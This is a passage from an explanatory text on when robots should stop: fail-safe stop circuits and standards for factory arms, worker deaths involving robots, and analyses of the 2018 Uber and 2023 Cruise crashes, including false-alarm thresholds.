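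The first row of the table shows that stopping can be the wrong response even for a small, slow robot on a flat floor. Alfred had no bumper and detected a collision by the rise in its motor current, by which time it was already pressing hard against the object. If it had stopped, the motor controller would have held the speed at zero and kept up the pressure, so Gat programmed Alfred to back away.

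## The factory robot arm: where stopping is safe

On 25 January 1979, the automated parts store at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, was not working properly, and a 25-year-old worker named Robert Williams climbed into the racks to fetch parts by hand. The arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle that was still running hit him in the head and killed him. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, writes that the robot kept working and that nobody found him for half an hour. A jury later ordered the manufacturer to pay his family $10 million. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, the family had argued that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise.

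A factory arm usually has a simpler policy than any of Brooks's robots. A programmer steers it to each position with a handheld control, the teach pendant, and the controller stores the positions and replays them. The program has no rule about people, so the arm hits anyone in its way unless a separate safety system detects them and intervenes. Modern factories build such a system around the arm, and it responds to nearly every problem by stopping the arm.

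### Circuits that stop the robot when they fail

A robot arm's emergency stop button has a normally closed contact. Current flows through the contact all the time and holds shut the relay that connects the motors to their power supply. Pressing the button opens the contact, and the relay disconnects the motors. A cut wire, a loose plug or a dead power supply interrupts the same current, so each of these faults also stops the robot. If the button worked like a doorbell instead, sending current to the controller only when pressed, nobody would discover a broken wire until someone pressed the button and the arm kept moving.

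Other devices can sit in the same loop, such as a switch on the gate in the safety fence, or a light curtain, which is a row of light beams that a person interrupts by walking through. An open gate and a broken wire have the same effect on the circuit, so either one stops the robot. The drawback is that a broken wire causes a false stop when nobody is near.

A raised arm would sag under its own weight if the motor power were cut, so the joints have brakes that engage when the power fails. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, an inspectors' manual from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, warns that a burst hydraulic line can also let an arm drop on a worker.

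The robot must also stay stopped. According to the trade magazine Control Design, the US electrical standard for industrial machines requires a stop that cuts the power at once to use relays that do not keep their last state, and someone must reset the machine afterwards.

### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories:

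| Stop category | What happens | Allowed as an emergency stop? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The motors lose power immediately | Yes |
| 1 | The controller brings the arm to a halt, then the motors lose power | Yes |
| 2 | The controller brings the arm to a halt, and the motors keep their power | No |

Engineers call category 0 an uncontrolled stop because nothing steers the arm while its brakes slow it down, so it may leave its programmed path. In category 1, the motors slow the arm, so it can stay on its path and keep hold of its load. This relies on the controller until the arm stops, but the power still goes off then.

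The machine's risk assessment determines whether its emergency stop is category 0 or 1. The standard also requires the emergency stop to override all other functions in every mode, according to a manual from the motor manufacturer JVL. In Brooks's architecture, by contrast, a higher layer could block the halt reflex.

*Stop Category*, by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, explains that engineers may not use a category 2 stop to stop a machine when there is danger. Yet OSHA describes a category 2 stop for arms that share their space with people. When a sensor detects somebody, the arm halts with its power on, and a safety function monitors whether it stays still. Any movement triggers an immediate stop similar to an emergency stop. The arm can resume by itself once the system confirms that nobody is there, which saves time and reduces wear on the switches. The two accounts are compatible if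 the protection comes from the monitoring, backed by the stronger stop.

An emergency stop helps only if someone notices the danger and can reach the button. The Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* describes it as a backup, not a primary means of reducing risk. An emergency stop probably would not have saved Williams, because he was out of sight in the racks. He needed a protective stop, which a gate switch or sensor triggers automatically.

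### How reliable the stop has to be

A normally closed circuit can still fail dangerously. A relay contact can weld itself shut, or two damaged wires can touch, and then current keeps flowing after someone presses the button. For redundancy, designers give each device two contacts on separate circuits and put two relays in the motor supply, so that either relay alone can cut the power. A safety controller compares the two circuits. If one indicates an open gate and the other a closed gate, the controller stops the robot and prevents a restart until someone has found the fault. In a factory, the resulting false stops are usually acceptable.

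If each relay has a one in a thousand chance of being stuck when needed, and their faults are independent, the chance that both are stuck is one in a million. However, the same heat or design error can disable both. And if nobody notices when the first relay sticks, the robot keeps running with only one working relay.

ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, defines performance levels (PL) from a to e. The level depends on the structure of the circuit, the reliability of the parts, how many faults the system detects by itself, and the precautions against several parts failing from a common cause. Each level corresponds to a range for the average probability per hour of a dangerous failure, which is one that leaves the safety function unable to work when someone needs it.

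| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | At the upper limit, one failure in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | 1.1 years |
| b | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 11 years |
| c | $10^{-6}$ to $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 38 years |
| d | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 114 years |
| e | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 1,140 years |

The last column assumes that the machine runs day and night. At the upper limit of PL d, a single robot would average one dangerous failure in 114 years, but a plant with 100 such robots accumulates 876,000 hours a year and would average nearly one annually. Such a failure injures someone only if a person needs the stop before anybody discovers the fault, which is why the standard gives credit for detecting faults early.

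### What the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 requires

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including the tool, the workpiece and the safeguards. ISO published new editions of both parts in February 2025, replacing the 2011 editions.

IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* describes how the rules for control systems changed. The old edition required PL d for all safety functions, and a circuit structure in which no single fault disables the function. The new Part 2 lists the safety functions separately and gives each a default level. This is PL d for a protective stop and for the function that holds a robot to reduced speed, at most 250 millimetres a second. The emergency stop needs only PL c by default, which fits its role as a backup. A designer may choose a different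 level, but only after a more thorough risk assessment. Part 1 also has a new class for robots too weak to pose a significant hazard, which usually need only PL b.

Many of the other changes spell out what careful readers had already inferred. Roberta Nelson Shea, who chaired the ISO working group on industrial robot safety, makes this point in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025). By her count, the new Part 1 requires more than 20 safety functions, where the 2011 edition required just a few. She also stresses that a robot cell can be protected without a fence, using scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions.

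Two additions concern stopping. The robot must have a normal stop, for use at the end of a shift, for example, that halts it safely without dropping its load. IBF Solutions notes that this should also discourage people from using the emergency stop as an off switch. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the risk assessment for Part 1 must now include reasonably foreseeable misuse.

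According to the official preview, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), Part 1 does not apply to medical robots or to service robots in places open to the public, so the hospital delivery robot falls outside its scope. Nor does it cover the hazards of movement when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform. On 7 September 2026 the EU listed both parts as harmonised standards, so a robot whose manufacturer follows them is presumed to meet the legal safety requirements they cover.

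### How far away a person has to be

A stop takes time, so the robot has to begin stopping while the person is still some distance away. For a fixed light curtain, the calculation in ISO 13855 is short. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives it as

$$S = K \cdot T + C$$

where $S$ is the distance from the curtain to the hazard, $K$ is the speed of the approaching person, $T$ is the time the whole system needs to stop, and $C$ allows for how far a hand can reach through the beams before the curtain detects it. The standard sets $K$ at 1.6 metres a second for a walking person. With a stopping time of half a second and a curtain that detects objects 30 millimetres wide, for which $C$ is 0.128 metres, the curtain has to stand about 0.93 metres from the hazard.

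If there is no fixed boundary, a robot can use speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors track people and the robot slows or stops as they approach. The minimum distance now depends on both movements. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work alongside people, supplied the formula, which *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* reproduces:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

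$S_h$ is how far the person can walk before the robot has stopped, $S_r$ is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake, and $S_s$ is its braking distance. $C$ allows for the person reaching into the sensor's field before it responds, $Z_d$ for error in the person's measured position, and $Z_r$ for error in the robot's.

Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres a second while the arm moves towards them at 1.0. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then needs 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop. The allowances add up to 0.2 metres.

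- During the full 0.5 seconds, the person covers $1.6 \times 0.5 = 0.8$ metres.
- During the reaction time, the arm covers $1.0 \times 0.1 = 0.1$ metres.
- Braking takes 0.2 metres and the allowances another 0.2.

The total is 1.3 metres. If the person is any closer, the arm may not stop in time. The person covers more than half of that distance by walking before the arm stops.

Turned round, the same calculation gives the highest speed the robot may have at a given distance. In the form that Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, use for a conventional safety system, it reads

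$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (a\,t_r)^2 + 2a(d - C)} - a\,t_r - v_h$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed, $t_r$ the reaction time, $a$ the braking deceleration, $d$ the current distance and $C$ the sum of all the allowances. The arm in the example brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. When the person is 1.3 metres away, it may move at 1.0 metre a second. At 0.8 metres it must slow to about half that speed, and at 0.36 metres it must stand still. The formula is a hand-written policy like the delivery robot's table, but with a smooth curve instead of rows.

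The formula's inputs can drift. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) works through a case in which the reaction takes 60 milliseconds longer, worn or overheated brakes slow the robot by only 1.2 metres per second squared, and the person's position is 10 centimetres less certain. The required distance grows by almost a metre, to 2.86 metres, mostly because of the brakes. A robot that still used the old distance would stop too late, even though its program had not changed.

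The calculation must also use the worst-case reaction time. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that engineers have to allow for the longest time the software can take, and for hardware faults, to reach a performance level. If a neural network usually detects a person in 50 milliseconds but occasionally needs 200, the calculation has to use 200. At a combined approach speed of 2.6 metres a second, the extra 150 milliseconds add 39 centimetres to the required separation distance.

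### Why a stop works in a factory

The arm's base is bolted to the floor, so the robot stays upright when its power goes off. A two-legged robot may fall over.

Engineers also know the workspace in advance. They can measure the arm's reach and stopping time, and keep people and vehicles out of the area within its reach, so a stopped arm is in nobody's way. The hospital robot that halts in front of oncoming stretchers is in the way because it shares its corridor with other people.

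Nothing depends on the arm continuing to move. A car door can wait for its next weld.

Finally, restarting the arm takes little time. Trained staff nearby can find out why it stopped, clear the cell and press reset, and the factory loses a few minutes' production. This condition is weaker than the others, because the total loss depends on how often the robot stops. Parma and colleagues used recorded human movements to simulate people walking around an arm as it moved objects back and forth for about four hours. With the conventional speed rule, the arm averaged 15 per cent of its normal speed and completed 41 laps. With a controller that let it swerve away from people, it completed 994, though it strayed far from its path. Frequent stops give a factory a reason to look for a better controller, but they can also tempt workers to bypass the safety system.

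Parma and colleagues kept the stop as a last resort in their second method, which limits how far the arm may swerve. When the controller can't find a movement that satisfies every constraint, it brakes as hard as the motors allow.

### When a stopped arm is still dangerous

A stop does not free a person whom the arm has pinned. When the power goes off, the brakes clamp the joints, and the arm can keep pressing. Gat's robot Alfred had a milder form of this problem and backed away after a collision. A factory arm may be too heavy to back away safely unless someone checks which way it will move. Rescuers can release the brakes by hand, but a raised arm may then drop. They can also drive the arm away slowly if the power still works and someone knows the controls.

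In 1981 Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker in Japan, climbed over a safety fence to repair a robot, which crushed him. Opening the fence would have cut the robot's power. Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, reports that Urada's colleagues could not help at first because they did not know how to switch the robot off.

It is better to prevent people from being trapped. In 1984 an American die-casting operator died after a robot pinned him between its back end and a fixed pole. CDC's *Occupational Fatality* (1985) found that neither he nor his colleagues seemed to have recognised the danger of the pole. More space behind the robot would have removed that danger. For arms designed to touch people safely, the 2025 standard limits force and pressure, and it distinguishes between a hand the arm has clamped and one it has only pushed aside.

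Engineers have to consider a suspended load separately from the arm. If an electromagnet or a vacuum pump holds a steel plate, cutting all power can drop the plate. To prevent this, designers can use a gripper held shut by springs, or keep the gripper powered when the arm stops.

Some processes also become dangerous when they stop halfway. An arm pouring molten metal cannot safely stop with its ladle tilted, and Part 1 of ISO 10218 does not cover the hazards of handling such loads. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) recommends that engineers define an approved way out of each stage of an action, such as finishing the step or returning to an earlier position. Gill-Lakhowal also recommends that they then test the robot by withdrawing, at random moments, its permission to act and checking that it follows the plan. An emergency stop cannot always wait for the robot to do this, so the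 designer must still decide what happens if the power goes off halfway.

### Deaths at work in the United States

Layne searched the US census of fatal work injuries for 1992 to 2017 and confirmed 41 deaths involving robots. The robot was fixed in place in 34 of the 41 deaths, and in 32 of the 41 a robot moving under its own power struck the person. Deaths remained fairly constant, at seven to nine in each period of about five years, while annual robot installations worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. That suggests the risk per robot fell, but Layne had no count of the people who worked near robots in the United States and so could not calculate a rate.

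The total is uncertain. Layne relied on keywords in short written accounts and thought this had probably missed some deaths. ISHN, a safety magazine, reported that an earlier count by researchers at the same institute found 61 deaths for 1992 to 2015. Such counts depend heavily on what researchers classify as a robot, because there is no agreed definition.

At least 24 of the 41 deaths happened during maintenance. The records describe the work in 17 of these cases, and in 12 of those 17 the person was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. These jobs often begin because the robot has stopped or is about to stop. The share of deaths that happened during maintenance rose from 42 per cent in the first half of the period to 73 per cent in the second, though Layne warns that the later records were more detailed.

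OSHA describes an accident involving a robot that had stopped but was still in automatic mode, waiting for a signal from a light sensor. A robot in that state can look exactly like one that is switched off. When a service worker cleaned the sensor's reflector, the sensor sent its normal signal again, and the robot resumed its program and struck the worker.

Layne did not record how often people had bypassed a guard, so the evidence comes from individual cases. Urada climbed over the fence. The die-casting operator crossed a safety rail to clean up scrap metal, three weeks after a week-long course in robotics. CDC judged that the rail was probably less effective against deliberate than accidental entry. A gate switch detects someone who opens the gate, but if someone climbs over the fence, the circuit stays closed and the robot keeps running. A scanner that covers the floor inside the fence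 can detect someone who enters either way.

People who program or repair a robot sometimes have to enter its work area while it has power. They should use manual mode, which limits the arm to 250 millimetres a second, and hold an enabling switch with three positions. The robot moves only while the switch is in the middle position, so it stops if the person lets go or clenches their hand in fright.

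For other repairs, Layne recommends a complete shutdown and lockout. The worker switches off the power, locks the switch in the off position with a personal padlock and keeps the key. The robot then can't start when a sensor is cleaned or a colleague uses the control panel.

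## The Uber crash of 2018: a stop held back to avoid false alarms

A false stop in a factory interrupts production for a few minutes, but a car that brakes hard for no reason at 70 kilometres an hour may be hit from behind. In 2018 Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing self-driving cars on public roads. Its engineers worried about false alarms, so they had programmed the cars to wait one second before braking in an emergency.

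At 9.58 pm on 18 March 2018, one of these cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The human operator behind the wheel had the job of watching the road and taking over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the crash from the car's records.

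### The last 5.6 seconds

The car carried radars, cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The software combined their data to detect objects and gave each object one of four labels: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or other. It then predicted where the object would go.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Label | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle | None |
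| 5.2 | 72 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 70 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
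| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of the object. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency, but it still did not brake for Herzberg. The car was slowing only because it was due to turn right at the next junction. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 63 kilometres an hour, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

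### How the label determined the path

Uber's software used an object's label to predict its path, whereas Shakey could drive round an obstacle without identifying it. Most labels came with a goal, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to continue along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no goal either, but the software could predict a crossing from the person's movement if the label stayed the same.

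The software also used an object's earlier positions, its track history, but discarded them whenever the label changed. Each time Herzberg's label changed, the software treated her as a new object with no known movement and predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough to build up some history, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a car or a cyclist would, and neither prediction put her in front of the car.

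The NTSB's times and lane widths allow a rough check of what Herzberg's full tracking history would have shown. In the 1.7 seconds after the first detection, she covered about 3 metres and entered the left lane. At that pace she would cross the 4.1-metre lane in another 2.4 seconds and reach the car's lane about 1.5 seconds before the car arrived, which is when the software first found an object there. When she entered the left lane, the car was still 74 metres away, and moderate braking of about 3 metres per second squared would have stopped it in time.

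Losing an object's history can delay braking even when the system classifies the object correctly. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports that when a car in highway driving stopped detecting the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds, its controller treated the vehicle as newly detected once it reappeared and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. The car crashed in 27.3 per cent of these runs.

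### Action suppression

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking beyond set limits. The limits were a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared and a jerk, the rate at which the deceleration builds up, of 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this action suppression. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said it had added the delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

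After that second, the software braked if braking within the limits could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, without braking hard to make the collision less severe. In Tempe, the delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact, and the software began the gradual slowdown.

Besides the delay, the limit on jerk also hindered braking. Within that limit, the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, but only 1.2 seconds remained when the software registered the emergency. If the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared from that moment, it would have reached the point of impact at about 28 kilometres an hour instead of 63. Herzberg would also have had a little more time to get clear.

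According to the NTSB's final report, the operator got no alert until the delay was over. Uber was relying on her to handle the emergency but gave her no signal that one had started. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* says instead that the system alerted her as the delay began.

The software held back every manoeuvre that exceeded the limits, without judging whether the particular hazard was real. The discussion under the blog post *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth* points out that an early press leak was wrong to suggest the software had dismissed Herzberg as a false alarm, as it might dismiss a plastic bag. One commenter defended a short delay of 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, since an object that appears from nowhere is often an error, but thought a full second far too long. Another would have sounded an alarm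 and braked mildly during the delay.

### Why the factory brakes were off

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for which system took priority if both sent it a command.

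Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active, in 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 16 kilometres an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse. However, when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the situation on a closed course, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably. In Volvo's simulation the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software registered an emergency, so prompt braking could have made a large difference even at that late stage.

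### Perception and written rules

The software's one perception failure was not recognising Herzberg as a pedestrian. The sensors had detected her in time, and the software tracked her position until the crash.

The rest came from rules that engineers had chosen. Under these rules, giving an object a new label erased its track history, the label determined the goal the system assigned to the object, and pedestrians away from a crosswalk were never assigned the goal of crossing. The engineers had also set the one-second delay and the braking limits, ruled out hard braking when a collision was unavoidable, and switched off Volvo's system.

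*Fast or Accurate?* (2022) interprets the crash as a poorly managed trade-off between accuracy and speed, in which the car did not resolve conflicting sensor information in time to brake. That describes the last second better than the four before it, when predicting her path from her positions alone would have been enough. One commenter on the blog post objected that software needs good classification to tell whether two successive readings belong to the same object, particularly with a bicycle seen from the side. This is difficult, but Uber's later software kept an object's history when its label changed.

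The NTSB expected a system under development to misclassify objects and criticised Uber for not managing that risk. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators said they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators for such encounters.

### The operator and the probable cause

The operator streamed a television show on her phone throughout the trip. She was looking down towards the phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her last downward glance began 6 seconds before the crash and lasted about 5 seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its log showed no activity. Nothing blocked her view of Herzberg, and the NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and prevent the crash.

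The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had contributed through inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and inadequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to monitor a system poorly when it rarely fails. It attributed all three failings to an inadequate safety culture. It also found that Herzberg had contributed by crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona Department of Transportation by not sufficiently overseeing the testing of automated vehicles.

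Uber originally put two people in each car but moved to one about five months before the crash. A camera recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the videos. The software's emergency rules therefore depended on one person doing a task that people are known to do badly.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash and resumed them in December 2018, on a loop of about 1.6 kilometres in Pittsburgh, at no more than 40 kilometres an hour. By then it had changed most of the rules that had failed in Tempe:

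- The software kept an object's track history when its label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross anywhere.
- Action suppression was gone. The software braked in an emergency even if it could only reduce the severity of a collision, and the jerk limit was four times as high.
- Volvo's warning and braking systems stayed on. Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which system took priority.
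- Two people rode in each car again, and a camera system sounded a chime if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

Uber also set up a separate safety department. When Uber ran the crash data through its newer software, the simulated car recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking with more than 4 seconds left. Uber reported no rise in false alarms after removing the delay, but it was now testing at little more than half the earlier top speed, which makes false alarms easier to avoid. The software changes dealt with the seconds before a collision, whereas in the 2023 Cruise crash a robotaxi caused injury by moving after it had stopped.

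### When stopping is worth it

Uber's delay was a crude answer to a problem that affects any robot with an automatic stop. Let $p$ be the probability that the robot will hit someone if it carries on, $C_{\text{hit}}$ the cost of a collision and $C_{\text{stop}}$ the cost of a false stop. Carrying on has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{hit}}$. If a stop always prevents the collision and costs something only when there was no danger, stopping has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{stop}}$. The robot should stop when the first is larger than the second, which gives

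$$p > \frac{C_{\text{stop}}}{C_{\text{stop}} + C_{\text{hit}}}$$

Motro, Ghosh and Bhat (2017) derive this threshold for collision alarms in *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection*. If a collision counts as 10,000 times as bad as a false stop, the threshold is 1/10,001, or about 0.0001. The robot should stop even if the chance of a collision is only slightly above one in ten thousand.

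But perception software can rarely estimate such small probabilities. If it reassesses a harmless object ten times a second, and one assessment in a thousand wrongly puts the object above the threshold, the car brakes needlessly every 100 seconds on average. Underestimates are harmful too. Motro and colleagues show that if the estimate is off by at most $\epsilon$, the expected cost of a decision can rise by up to $\epsilon\,(C_{\text{stop}} + C_{\text{hit}})$. Here an error of 0.001 can add 10 to the expected cost, as much as ten false stops.

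Object detectors involve the same choice. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) keep a detection if the probability that it is a real object is at least $1/(1+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the number of false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed object. This is the same formula, with $\lambda$ as the ratio of the harm of a miss to the harm of a false alarm. When they required a standard camera detector to miss no more than 20 per cent of objects at night, they had to accept between 43 and 117 false alarms per image.

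### Raising the threshold

The simplest way to get rid of false stops is to raise the threshold. If engineers raise it from 0.0001 to 0.01, the robot behaves as though a collision were only 99 times as bad as a false stop. When the chance of a collision is 0.005, the robot carries on, although the expected harm of doing so is about 50 times that of stopping.

A higher threshold is reasonable if false stops are very harmful. *Vision Zero* (2019) explains that manufacturers tune automatic emergency brakes to give extremely few false alarms because sudden braking is itself dangerous, and that the brakes miss more real collisions as a result. If the harm of a false stop on a fast road is set at 100 rather than 1, the threshold rises to about 0.01 without anyone undervaluing a collision.

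*GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) measures the trade-off between missed collisions and false stops in a simulated car driven by a neural network, with a separate hand-written rule that can brake. The developers replayed recordings of 41 front collisions and 62 drives without incident. With a sensitive setting, the rule called for braking at least a second before impact in 36 of the collisions, but it also called for braking in 38 of the 62 harmless drives. A stricter setting reduced the false stops to 15 drives but caught only 24 collisions. Many of the false stops happened because cars parked at the kerb appeared to stick out into the lane.

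They then tested the car with a setting between these two in 150 simulated scenes, twice. Collisions that were the car's fault fell from 35 and 33 to 12 and 10, but scenes in which another vehicle hit it from behind rose from 15 in each run to 25 and 23. The competition they had entered barely penalised rear-end collisions, which they warned would be a severe hazard on a real road. Designers of learned robot arms also have to choose an alarm threshold, but stopping an arm does not risk a collision with traffic behind it.

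### Waiting for confirmation

The other remedy is to wait and check again, as Uber's software did. This helps mainly against brief glitches, because the same cause can make successive readings wrong. For example, a parked car that seems to block the lane in one image will probably seem to block it in the next.

A car also keeps moving during any delay in braking. At 70 kilometres an hour it covers 19 metres in one second, and Uber's car was 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. In *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026) describe a separate emergency brake that has its own lidar and waits much less. The lidar scans ten times a second, and two or three consecutive scans must indicate danger before the car brakes, which adds 0.1 to 0.2 seconds after the first. At Uber's speed, a car would travel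 2 to 4 metres in that time, although they tested their braking rule only in simulation and at up to 30 kilometres an hour.

Their rule skips the wait if a newly detected object is already very close and blocks enough of the car's path. Otherwise it counts scans separately for each tracked object and restarts the count if the object gets a new identity. The delay therefore stays short only if the software recognises successive readings as the same object, which Uber's software failed to do each time it changed Herzberg's label.

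## The Cruise crash of 2023: a fallback manoeuvre that caused injury

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi made by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco while driving without a human on board. It stopped within two seconds, but then moved off again with the woman trapped underneath, because Cruise had programmed it to pull over after certain kinds of collision.

### Two ways to stop a car

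An automated car sometimes cannot or should not continue a trip, for example when a sensor fails or snow blocks the road. It should then reach a minimal risk condition, which SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard that defines the vocabulary of driving automation, describes as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. Under the standard, the car may stop in its current path or leave the traffic lane first.

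A car needs little more than working brakes to stop in its lane, and it crosses only the road directly ahead. But it then blocks the lane, and another vehicle may hit it. Pulling over gets the car out of traffic, but it has to keep driving, steer and find a clear path, possibly across a cycle lane. The right choice depends on the road and on what has gone wrong. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, suggests the hard shoulder for a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault, and an immediate halt for a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar.

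Cruise had similarly ranked its cars' faults in five "degraded states". In the two mildest, a car could finish its shift or its current trip. In the third it pulled over, and in the fourth it slowed gradually while avoiding places such as junctions. In the fifth, it had lost its main driving system and stopped quickly in its lane. A separate set of rules determined the response to a collision.

### From the crosswalk to the final stop

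Cruise hired an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to analyse the car's data, and released Exponent's report with some passages blacked out (Cruise, 2024). In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the safety engineer Philip Koopman combined the report's timelines with those from a law firm's inquiry into the company.

At 9.29 pm the robotaxi was waiting at a red light in the right-hand lane, beside a Nissan with a human driver. The light turned green and both cars drove towards the crosswalk on the far side of the junction. A woman then started to cross from the right, against the pedestrian signal.

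| Seconds from impact | Robotaxi's speed (km/h) | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −7.9 | 9 | The woman steps into the robotaxi's lane |
| −5.3 | 22 | She leaves that lane and enters the Nissan's |
| −4.7 | 24 | She stops in front of the Nissan, probably because of oncoming traffic |
| −2.9 | 28 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h without braking |
| −0.78 | 30 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead of it |
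| −0.25 | 31 | The robotaxi's software orders braking and a swerve to the right |
| 0 | 30 | The robotaxi's front bumper hits her |
| 0.23 | Slowing | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 to 8.8 | Up to 12 | It pulls forward, drags her about 6 metres and stops again |

The robotaxi came to rest with a rear wheel on her legs. She survived with severe injuries, and the driver of the Nissan fled.

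### Missed chances to slow down

The robotaxi's software had been tracking the woman for 38 seconds by the time of the impact, and it had correctly labelled her as a pedestrian until the Nissan hit her. While she was crossing its lane, the robotaxi more than doubled its speed. A neural network that predicted other road users' movements had correctly indicated that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman objects that Californian law requires a driver to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. A slower car would also have had more time to react when she came back into its lane.

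4.8 seconds before the impact, the software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. The planner compared each path with the robotaxi's own route but did not account for a possible collision between the two. The robotaxi did not slow down in response to the approaching collision or the collision itself.

During Cruise's first analysis, staff called it an "insane hypothetical" to expect the software to track a pedestrian through such a crash. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman (2024) argues that it is quite foreseeable for a vehicle to throw a pedestrian into another lane. Even if engineers cannot predict the person's path, they can have the car slow down whenever a collision seems likely nearby.

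The software began to lose track of the pedestrian within a second of the Nissan hitting her. When she landed in front of the robotaxi, the software detected an object in the road but could not reliably identify it. Cruise's software treated the object as a possible person and braked hard, whereas Uber's had held back hard braking.

The command to brake came about half a second after she landed, and the robotaxi slowed by less than 1 kilometre an hour before it hit her. Exponent calculated that a command at the moment she landed would have been just early enough to avoid hitting her. A rough estimate from Exponent's braking figures suggests that a command a quarter of a second after she landed would have reduced the impact speed from 30 to about 20 kilometres an hour. Exponent thought a human driver would probably have hit her too, since even people who expect a hazard take more than a second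 to react. Koopman accepts that some delay may be unavoidable and connects it to the problem of false stops.

### Front or side

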